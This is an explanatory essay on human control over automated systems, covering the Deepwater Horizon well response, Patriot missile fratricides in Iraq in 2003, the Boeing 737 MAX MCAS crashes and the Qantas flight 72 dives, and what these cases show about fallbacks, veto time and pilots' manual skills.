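The one accepted fallback was a relief well, which meets the first well deep underground so that engineers can plug the first well with cement. BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production expected the drilling to take about 100 days. Every other method was new or untried at that depth. On 7 May, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome towards the leak, but gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush inside it, and the dome began to float up towards the ships.

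In late May, BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping in heavy mud, a method called a top kill. One of its engineers warned that this would not work if more than about 13,000 barrels a day were escaping. The official estimate was 5,000, but the government later put the flow at that time at about 60,000.

The top kill failed, and BP's explanation for the failure caused more delay. BP told officials that the mud had probably escaped through ruptured pressure-relief discs in the well's lining. If so, sealing the top could force oil out through the same holes and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP had been considering a second preventer on top of the first as its next step, but now dropped the idea in favour of collecting oil with ships. Several government scientists later thought that the mud had been too weak for the flow. The well stayed open for another 48 days.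 Better measurement would have removed one reason for waiting, though some delay would have remained because the equipment still had to be ready.

The government had the authority to overrule BP throughout, but at first it lacked the expertise. When senior officials asked two employees of the offshore regulator what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. After the top kill, government scientists began to challenge BP's plans in detail.

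BP finally stopped the flow with a capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that had three rams. Pilots practised on a piece of riser lying on the seabed, then used underwater vehicles to unbolt the stump of the riser and fix the stack in its place. They finished on 12 July. BP closed the stack at 2:25 p.m. on 15 July, 87 days after the flow into the Gulf began.

BP and the government had agreed in advance that the pressure in the closed well would determine how long the test could run. A pressure below 6,000 pounds per square inch would suggest serious damage to the well, and BP would have to reopen it within six hours. Between 6,000 and 7,500, the test could run for 24 hours, and above 7,500, for 48. The pressure was just over 6,600 and rising slowly. According to one model, the well could be leaking 3,500 barrels a day into the rock, and the science advisers wanted to reopen it at once.

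Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard reminded them of the 24 hours, and they kept the stack shut overnight. Government scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape before oil reached the seabed, and officials had set a limit of 20,000. At 3,500 barrels a day, the leak would have taken nearly six days to reach that limit, which supports Cook's case for waiting. By morning Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey, working from a phone photograph of the pressure curve, had shown that a partly emptied reservoir could explain the reading without a serious leak. The stack stayed closed, and on 19 September the government declared the well dead.

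According to MIT Sloan (2024), federal teams estimated that 53,000 to 62,000 barrels of oil had escaped each day, for a total of about 4.9 million. BP told the inquiry that this figure was 20 to 50% too high. In 2015 a federal judge settled on 4 million barrels to calculate BP's fine. Ships had collected about 0.8 million of those barrels before the oil reached the sea.

### The rules since 2010

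Oil companies in the Gulf now share capping stacks, which they keep ready on land through bodies such as the Marine Well Containment Company. A capping stack is a fallback for a failed preventer because it has its own rams and does not depend on the preventer's pods. Underwater vehicles are still needed to install it, and the well must be strong enough to hold the pressure.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the U.S. offshore safety regulator since 2011, combined its requirements for blowout preventers into a single rule in 2016. The rule also covered the containment of subsea blowouts and the live monitoring of wells, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. BSEE requires a blind shear ram that can cut pipe against the highest pressure the well might produce, a requirement that would have ruled out the weakness at Macondo.

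Before the accident, neither US rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman. Both changed, but the CSB warned in 2014 that the new tests could still miss faults like those at Macondo. In DNV's first round of tests, for example, the yellow pod completed the deadman sequence three times out of three despite a miswired valve and a failing battery, though the first closure was late. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the ram closed. To find the miswiring, someone has to test each coil alone and then both together.

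Routine tests do not include cutting pipe, because doing so can damage the blades. Under Norway's industry guideline, which the country's regulator treats as the standard, a preventer should fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal around a pipe or close an open hole. The guideline sets no such figure for cutting a pipe and sealing the well.

In February 2026, BSEE proposed loosening part of its 2023 revision. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin analysing a preventer failure, and BSEE would clarify what they must report about failures and the qualifications of independent inspectors. In a letter to tribal nations, BSEE (2026) said that the proposal would not change the operating requirements for preventers or harm safety. The claim about safety is harder to accept, because rigs use preventers of similar design. A fault that one operator finds may be present on other wells,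 which could run for another month before anyone starts to look for the cause.

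## Patriot missile batteries: seconds in which to overrule a machine

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. The US Army began using it in 1984. A Patriot crew may have less than one minute to act, whereas the crew at Macondo had 52 minutes but did not know they needed to act. A computer therefore performs most of the steps, and in one mode it fires unless a person prevents it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

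### How much time a crew has

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar detects a ballistic missile 90 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. The battery has to hit it at least 15 kilometres out, because a warhead that breaks open overhead can still do harm. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that commanders in Iraq feared chemical warheads and so wanted missiles intercepted at high altitude.

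Let *R* be the distance at detection, *d* the distance at interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *m* the time the machine needs for its own steps. The crew then has

(*R* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u* − *m*

seconds to decide. With an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second and a machine that needs 10 seconds, the budget looks like this:

| | Missile at 1.5 km/s | Missile at 3 km/s |
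|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile reaches the interception point | 50 s | 25 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −15 s | −15 s |
| Tracking, classifying, predicting the impact, choosing a launcher | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for the crew | 25 s | 0 s |

An operator can press a button in much less than 25 seconds, but first has to notice the track, read its details, perhaps ask headquarters, and decide. If five missiles arrive together, the operator has an average of five seconds for each. The faster missile leaves no time to decide, and the battery fires only just soon enough. Earlier warning helps a great deal, since a radar that detected the slower missile at 180 kilometres would give the crew another minute.

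### Approval and veto

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

The choice of mode matters most when the crew does nothing, perhaps because they are confused, out of contact or busy with another track. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire without the crew's approval, so an enemy missile may get through. In automatic mode, it fires without approval and may kill a friendly pilot unless the crew recognises the mistake and vetoes the launch in time.

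Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to fight at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. A commander under nuclear attack would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and a radar track is much easier to misread, so early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

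That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews would not have had time to approve each step of an interception by hand. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automation in this way. He also criticises the design of the automatic mode, which is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

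### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains what the Patriot battery's crew saw.

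The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery's IFF (identification friend or foe) system sent a coded radio signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

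The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Unknown to the airmen, the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. The battery could not check the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

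The crew could not have fixed any of that in a minute, but they could have waited. The board concluded that if they had, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so their power to approve a launch did not protect the Tornado either.

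US investigators found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful for preventing a repeat because it includes decisions about criteria, routes and training that people had far more than a minute to make.

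### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

Hawley writes that on 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, wanting them only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target already on the system, so the first available launcher fired.

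The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of the flight and destroys it by hitting it. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CBS News reported that he was on a bombing run near Karbala.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. According to a CBS report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, crews had been seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. An operator cannot identify the false tracks just from knowing that some exist.

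The standby order held fire until someone lifted it, but there was no further step before firing. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left the crew to approve or refuse a launch. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. BP's engineers at Macondo had a similar problem when they pumped fluid into a panel without knowing which ram it controlled.

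### Deciding before the missile appears

If a minute is too short for careful judgement, people can make their decisions earlier, as Wiener advised for any machine that acts faster than its operator. They can choose the mode, mark out zones, order batteries to hold fire and write the rules for identifying targets. Each of these choices might have saved an aircraft in 2003, but each also has drawbacks.

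| Decision made in advance | Possible effect in 2003 | Who or what it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use semi-automatic mode | No launch at the ghost track without approval | People in the path of a missile too fast for the crew to approve a launch |
| Set safe corridors for returning aircraft | A different route for the Tornado | Targets that an enemy can reach through a corridor |
| Order batteries to hold fire | No launch at either aircraft | Everyone the battery protects |
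| Narrow the criteria for a hostile missile | The Tornado might not have fitted them | The battery, if the enemy has an unexpected weapon |

Some zone decisions have almost no downside. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. Better identification also has little downside, since it protects friendly aircraft without sparing enemy ones. After the British inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises and nobody had fixed it.

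An order to hold fire is the surest way to protect friendly pilots, but it leaves everyone else most exposed to incoming missiles. After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain it. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

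In 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's software had lost track of time because it had run too long without a restart. An order to hold fire would have left the soldiers just as exposed. By the stopping rule given earlier, blocking a launch does little harm when no missile is coming but may lead to dozens of deaths when one is, and the crew may not know which case they are in.

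People who set rules in advance also have less knowledge to work with. Those who set the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had plenty of time, but they did not allow for a Tornado descending to a Kuwaiti airfield whose transponder was not responding. Someone therefore needs to revise such rules when a war starts, using what is known about the enemy and the airspace.

### What US policy requires

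US policy on such weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

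The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Developing one normally requires a review by senior officials. Certain defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt if they protect crewed bases or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, and if they target equipment rather than people. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot's automatic mode closely resembles these exempt systems, in which the operator in effect has a veto because approving each engagement would take too long.

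The condition about damage works well for a gun that fires hundreds of rounds, since an operator who sees the first few go astray can stop the rest. A Patriot battery can't meet it nearly as easily, because the first missile fired in error may destroy an aircraft.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide the review but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, and called for transparent reviews, few waivers and a treaty with binding prohibitions. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline has passed, but no new version appears to have been published by mid-November 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

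Even a clear directive would work only if people followed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

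### Whether a veto of a few seconds is real control

Hawley thinks human control of Patriot has often been nominal. The military requires "positive human control" of such systems but has never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body" at the console. He considers a system with a badly trained crew fully automatic in practice. A general who asked for his laboratory's help described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Bainbridge's vigilance studies suggest that people cannot keep that kind of watch. Crews' skills also erode, as airline pilots' do. *Machine Failing* is more pessimistic and suggests that even experienced crews probably could not have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had.

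But the same shootings suggest that a brief chance to veto can be enough. The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, as they could have. The Army's board believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor that hit the F/A-18, though Hawley disagrees. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which would make little sense if operators could never use it in time. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that tried to supervise each launch too closely.

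In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, all successfully or probably successfully, and shot down two friendly aircraft. A crew that let every launch go ahead would have had the same result, while one that vetoed every launch would have saved both aircraft but let all nine missiles through. To do better than either, operators need information that the computer has not already used, such as a flight plan, another radar's picture or a call from headquarters. They had little of it in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone".

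False alarms were also likely in that war because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. The two mistaken shootings amount to an error rate of only about one in 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the eleven engagements. If there had been many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same software would have been right far more often, and a crew would have had better reason to trust it.

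A crew with a few seconds to veto the system therefore has real control only if it has independent information and has practised spotting false alarms. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and a working control, but little information apart from what came from the system they were supposed to check. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and has added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that the training was still too short, that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

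### Drones

Small drones are much slower than ballistic missiles, so the crew's difficulty is usually how many arrive at once. In another invented example, a drone that flies at 50 metres a second and comes into view 5 kilometres away takes 100 seconds to arrive, which is enough time to consider one target comfortably. If 20 drones arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each, less the time the weapon needs to work. An operator who can approve each shot against a single drone may only have time to veto shots against a swarm, or not even that.

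On 28 September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the supply of counter-drone systems. Commanders must now weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Like the override reports mentioned earlier, this paperwork may discourage people from refusing. The memorandum doesn't change the existing rules on operational use, so its immediate effect is on how soon a unit gets the equipment, not on the operator's authority to fire or hold fire.

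## Boeing 737 MAX: switching off the computer and trimming by hand

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from 1967. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Unlike a Patriot crew, the Ethiopian pilots had minutes rather than seconds, identified the system that was pushing the nose down, and had switches to disconnect it and a hand-turned wheel to use in its place. The switches disconnected the system, but the pilots could not turn the wheel.

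### The tailplane and its controls

The tailplane, or horizontal stabilizer, is the small wing at the back of an aircraft that keeps the nose from rising or dropping. Hinged surfaces called elevators run along the rear edge of a 737's tailplane, and the pilots move them by pulling or pushing the control column. To avoid pulling or pushing all the time, the pilots *trim* the aircraft by tilting the whole tailplane until the nose stays where they want it. The tailplane is tilted by a long threaded rod called the jackscrew, which an electric motor turns when a pilot presses the thumb switches on the control column. Cables also connect the jackscrew to a wheel beside each pilot's knee, which has a fold-out handle for cranking by hand.

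The MAX can also trim itself. When the wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the *angle of attack*) while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilts the tailplane to push the nose down. An aircraft should never reach such angles in normal flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that US rules require the column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack increases, and that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the European regulator's flight tests confirmed that the MAX remains stable and can land safely without MCAS. A crew therefore loses almost nothing by switching MCAS off, and by the stopping rule given earlier they should do so at the first sign of trouble.

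*Stabilizer Trim* (2018), a post on the technical blog Satcom Guru, explains that pilots of the previous generation of 737 could cut off the autopilot's trim commands alone and keep their thumb switches working. On the MAX, either of the two cut-out switches disconnected the motor from both the computer and the thumb switches, so a pilot who wanted to stop MCAS had to give up powered trim and turn the trim wheel by hand.

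### Flight 302

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its two recorders. The times are in UTC, three hours behind local time. Tailplane positions run from 0 units (fully nose down) to 17 (fully nose up), with 4 as neutral.

| Time | Event | Tailplane position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left angle-of-attack sensor fails just after lift-off | 5.6 |
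| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and trims nose down | 5.6 to 4.6 |
| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | The flaps are up, and MCAS runs for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS runs again; from 05:40:28 the captain trims nose up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut off electric trim | 2.3 |
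| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the tailplane does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the wheel | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:10 | The crew restore electric trim | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The cockpit was confusing before MCAS activated. The failed left sensor gave an angle of 74.5 degrees, and the right one about 15. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an impending stall, and corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays. Once the autopilot engaged, it lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that the aircraft's computers had calculated wrongly from the same reading. The engines stayed near take-off power.

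MCAS started when the autopilot was off and the flaps had finished retracting. By the end of its first activation, the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) of force. The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches 35 seconds after MCAS had started, and the captain agreed at once.

For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, and the aircraft climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. But the first officer also had to work the radio and crank the trim wheel. When he tried the wheel, he reported within seconds that it was not working.

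At 05:43:04 the captain said that they were not getting enough pitch. A few seconds later, the cockpit microphone picked up a click that sounded like the cut-out switches being turned back on. The crew tried to engage the autopilot, and the flight recorder logged two short nose-up trim inputs, which it could record only with both switches in their normal position. Restoring power let the pilots use the trim motor again, but it also reconnected MCAS, which ran again five seconds after the last of those inputs. The aircraft dived at more than 40 degrees and hit the ground at around 500 knots, killing all 157 people on board.

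### Why the wheel would not turn

When the tailplane is pushing the nose down, pilots hold the nose up by pulling the column, which raises the elevators at the back of the tailplane. Air presses down on the raised elevators and, because the tailplane pivots near its rear, forces its front edge up, the direction in which MCAS has already moved it. To trim the nose up, someone turning the wheel has to draw the front edge down against that load. Pulling harder to stay in the air therefore makes the wheel harder to turn. Satcom Guru (2019) explains that the forces on the tailplane and elevators combine to load the jackscrew heavily. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* describes the jackscrew as effectively paralysed.

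Speed makes it worse. For the same tailplane and elevator angles, the air load is roughly proportional to

½ × *ρ* × *v*²,

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* the speed through it. An aircraft at 340 knots has about 2.4 times the load it has at 220 knots, since (340 / 220)² is about 2.4. The first officer tried the wheel at around 340 knots or more.

But slowing down might not have been enough. Investigators tested the wheel and graded it from "not movable" to movable with some difficulty, according to results reproduced in a pilots' forum post, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*. With the trim at around 2.5 units, close to its position on the flight, the tester could not complete one turn even at 220 knots. The trade magazine FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* also reports that in some situations pilots struggled to trim by hand or could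 not do so at all.

The wheel therefore met only part of the definition of a fallback given at the start. It was in the cockpit and the procedures, and it worked when the aircraft was nearly in trim. But it failed when a runaway tailplane had put the aircraft far out of trim, which is when pilots need it most.

### A technique missing from later manuals

Pilots once learned how to free the trim wheel. According to The Air Current, instructors on the 737-200, an early version of the aircraft, taught that cranking would not work while the pilots were pulling back on the column. Boeing's training manual for that version described a "roller coaster" technique. The pilots first raise the nose as far as they can, then relax their pull. As the nose falls, the load on the elevators drops and one pilot can crank the wheel. They pull up again before losing too much height, and repeat the cycle until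 the aircraft is back in trim.

According to a forum discussion, *The Boeing 737 use of the Roller Coaster method*, the manuals for the Boeing 707 and 727 also had these instructions. The later 737 manual still mentioned that pilots might need to "aerodynamically relieve the air-loads to allow manual trimming", but it didn't explain how. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills through disuse. Here the instructions had also disappeared, so a pilot could read the whole manual without learning the technique.

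One crew tried trimming by hand in a simulator of the previous 737 generation, starting at 10,000 feet and 250 knots with the tailplane well out of position. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* reports that they could not turn the trim wheel until they relieved the load with a series of controlled descents.

It is much less certain that the technique would have saved flight 302. When the crew cut off the trim, they were only 1,500 feet above the airfield and had good reason not to let the nose drop. By the time they restored power to the trim, they had more height, but they were also flying faster, with the engines still near take-off power. They would probably have had to reduce engine power first, and each descent would have added speed.

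### How far the crew contributed

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause. NTSB (2022), the US accident investigation agency, took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the final report omitted them. France's agency, BEA, which had read the flight recorders for Ethiopia, also published its comments, in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. Neither agency tried to clear Boeing. BEA agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but thought the report should also have explained the crew's actions, especially in the first minute and a half, before MCAS ran.

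BEA objects that the stick shaker should have prompted the crew to follow the stall procedure, which begins by disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the throttle stayed on automatic. Neither pilot mentioned the messages warning that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crew also left the power high after the overspeed warning sounded. BEA suggests that events overwhelmed the first officer, who had 361 flying hours by the Ethiopian count.

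The most important of these criticisms is that the captain did not use the electric trim for long enough. His nine-second input undid the second MCAS activation, but he never fully corrected the first. At the same rate, about 12 more seconds would have returned the tailplane to 4.6 units, its position before MCAS started. If the crew had then used the cut-out switches, they could have flown on with little force on the column. BEA notes that crews in Boeing's simulator found it instinctive to trim until the force was gone. But those pilots were taking part in an evaluation and presumably had a better idea of what to expect than a crew just after take-off.

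The crew had some official guidance. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway tailplane to the flight manual. The procedure included a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before cutting off the electric trim, but no warning that the manual trim wheel might jam if they didn't. Ethiopian Airlines distributed its information about MCAS through an electronic document system. BEA says this system gave the airline no way to check whether crews had understood the material.

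Boeing also wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly use both the electric trim and the cut-out switches, according to Broderick in *Early Simulator Trials Foreshadowed Boeing 737 MAX Pilot Issues*. But Boeing's own test pilots had reacted differently in a simulator six years before the Lion Air accident.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance played an even greater role than the design, which seems too strong. Better use of the electric trim would probably have saved the aircraft, and the Ethiopian report is weaker for neglecting this. But the test at 220 knots is evidence against BEA's view that excessive speed was largely what made the wheel unmanageable. A crew that had reduced power and then followed the cut-out procedure with the tailplane at 2.3 units would probably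 still have found the wheel almost immovable. The design left the pilots about half a minute to trim thoroughly before cutting off the motor, while alarms sounded and one of them pulled hard on the column.

### What regulators changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, each with a list of required changes. MCAS now needs readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and the crew receive an alert. MCAS can act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle. The flight control computers also monitor each other and stop erroneous trim commands.

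Another change limits how far MCAS can tilt the tailplane, so that pilots can always control the aircraft with the column alone, without electric trim or the manual trim wheel. A crew could now survive the failure at Addis Ababa without touching the trim wheel.

The manual trim wheel is still the fallback for other trim failures. EASA judged that the greatest force pilots might need to turn it was acceptable, provided that crews used the new procedures and training. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It also required Boeing to separate some wiring after finding that a fault in one bundle could move the tailplane without a command. Each pilot had to complete practical training on stabilizer trim and runaway stabilizers. A new procedure allows pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling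 its circuit breaker, which removes a distraction.

Relatives of the passengers on flight 302 and the British pilots' union argued for a third source of angle-of-attack data. A computer can't tell from two conflicting readings alone which is wrong, but with three it can usually reject the one that differs. The FAA replied that the MAX can land safely without MCAS, so switching it off after a disagreement is enough. This is a good answer for MCAS but a weaker one for the rest of the aircraft, because EASA found that the 737's systems increasingly depended on angle-of-attack data and that the design relied heavily on the crew to manage a failed sensor. Boeing agreed to develop an improvement for a later model, the 737-10, and to add it to aircraft already in service.

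### When the fallback is another computer

In its answer to the families, the FAA also explains that when an aircraft cannot fly without an automatic system, designers must ensure that the system keeps working after any single failure. On the Airbus A380 and A350, no cables or rods connect the cockpit to the tail. The pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If one computer fails, another takes over. Airbus uses two types of computer, with different hardware and software, as independent backups for each other. A separate electrical backup can move some of the surfaces if every flight control computer fails.

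The computers can also fly the aircraft in simpler modes. In what Airbus calls normal law, they interpret the pilot's command and add protections, such as lowering the nose to prevent a stall. Alternate law removes some of these protections, and in direct law the control surfaces follow the stick. A crew that loses normal law still has powered controls, so they don't have to overcome the air load by hand, as the pilots of flight 302 tried to do.

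Those computers can also cause the problem. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and about two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched nose down. It lost 650 feet before the pilots recovered it. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again and lost another 400 feet. The dives threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of them, 12 seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

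Australian investigators traced the dives to the way the flight control computers filtered out bad data. When an angle-of-attack value suddenly jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could treat it as valid. This happened on flight 72, and the stall protection and a related function pitched the nose down, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

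The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. The false command lasted less than two seconds, too short for anyone to identify the computer responsible and switch it off. Another primary computer wouldn't have helped, because all three used the same filtering method. The computers were better protected against a broken component than against a mistake in their shared design.

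After the second dive, the system changed to alternate law, which does not include the stall protection that had lowered the nose. The faulty unit continued to send bad data, but the aircraft did not dive again. Losing the protection mattered little in level cruise, and the crew still had full power to the controls. Airbus later rewrote the filter. In more than 28 million flight hours, investigators knew of no other A330 or A340 on which this flaw had caused a dive, so it would be hard to argue that pilots would be safer with cables.

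### Whether airline pilots can still fly by hand

A simpler mode helps only if the pilots can use it. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and abnormal situations with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

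Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and people concentrate harder when someone is grading them. But the result resembles BEA's account of flight 302. The captain could pull hard enough to climb with the tailplane badly out of position, but the crew had more difficulty recognising that the speed displays disagreed, remembering that the engines were near take-off power, and working out what one faulty sensor had done. Stress and a noisy cockpit could explain these difficulties without any loss of skill, so the accident is at most a parallel.

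Other studies find that handling skills weaken too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings several of them together. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) linked airline pilots' manual flying in a simulator to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or the time since flight school, so a senior captain who hasn't practiced recently may fly less well by hand than thousands of logged hours would suggest.

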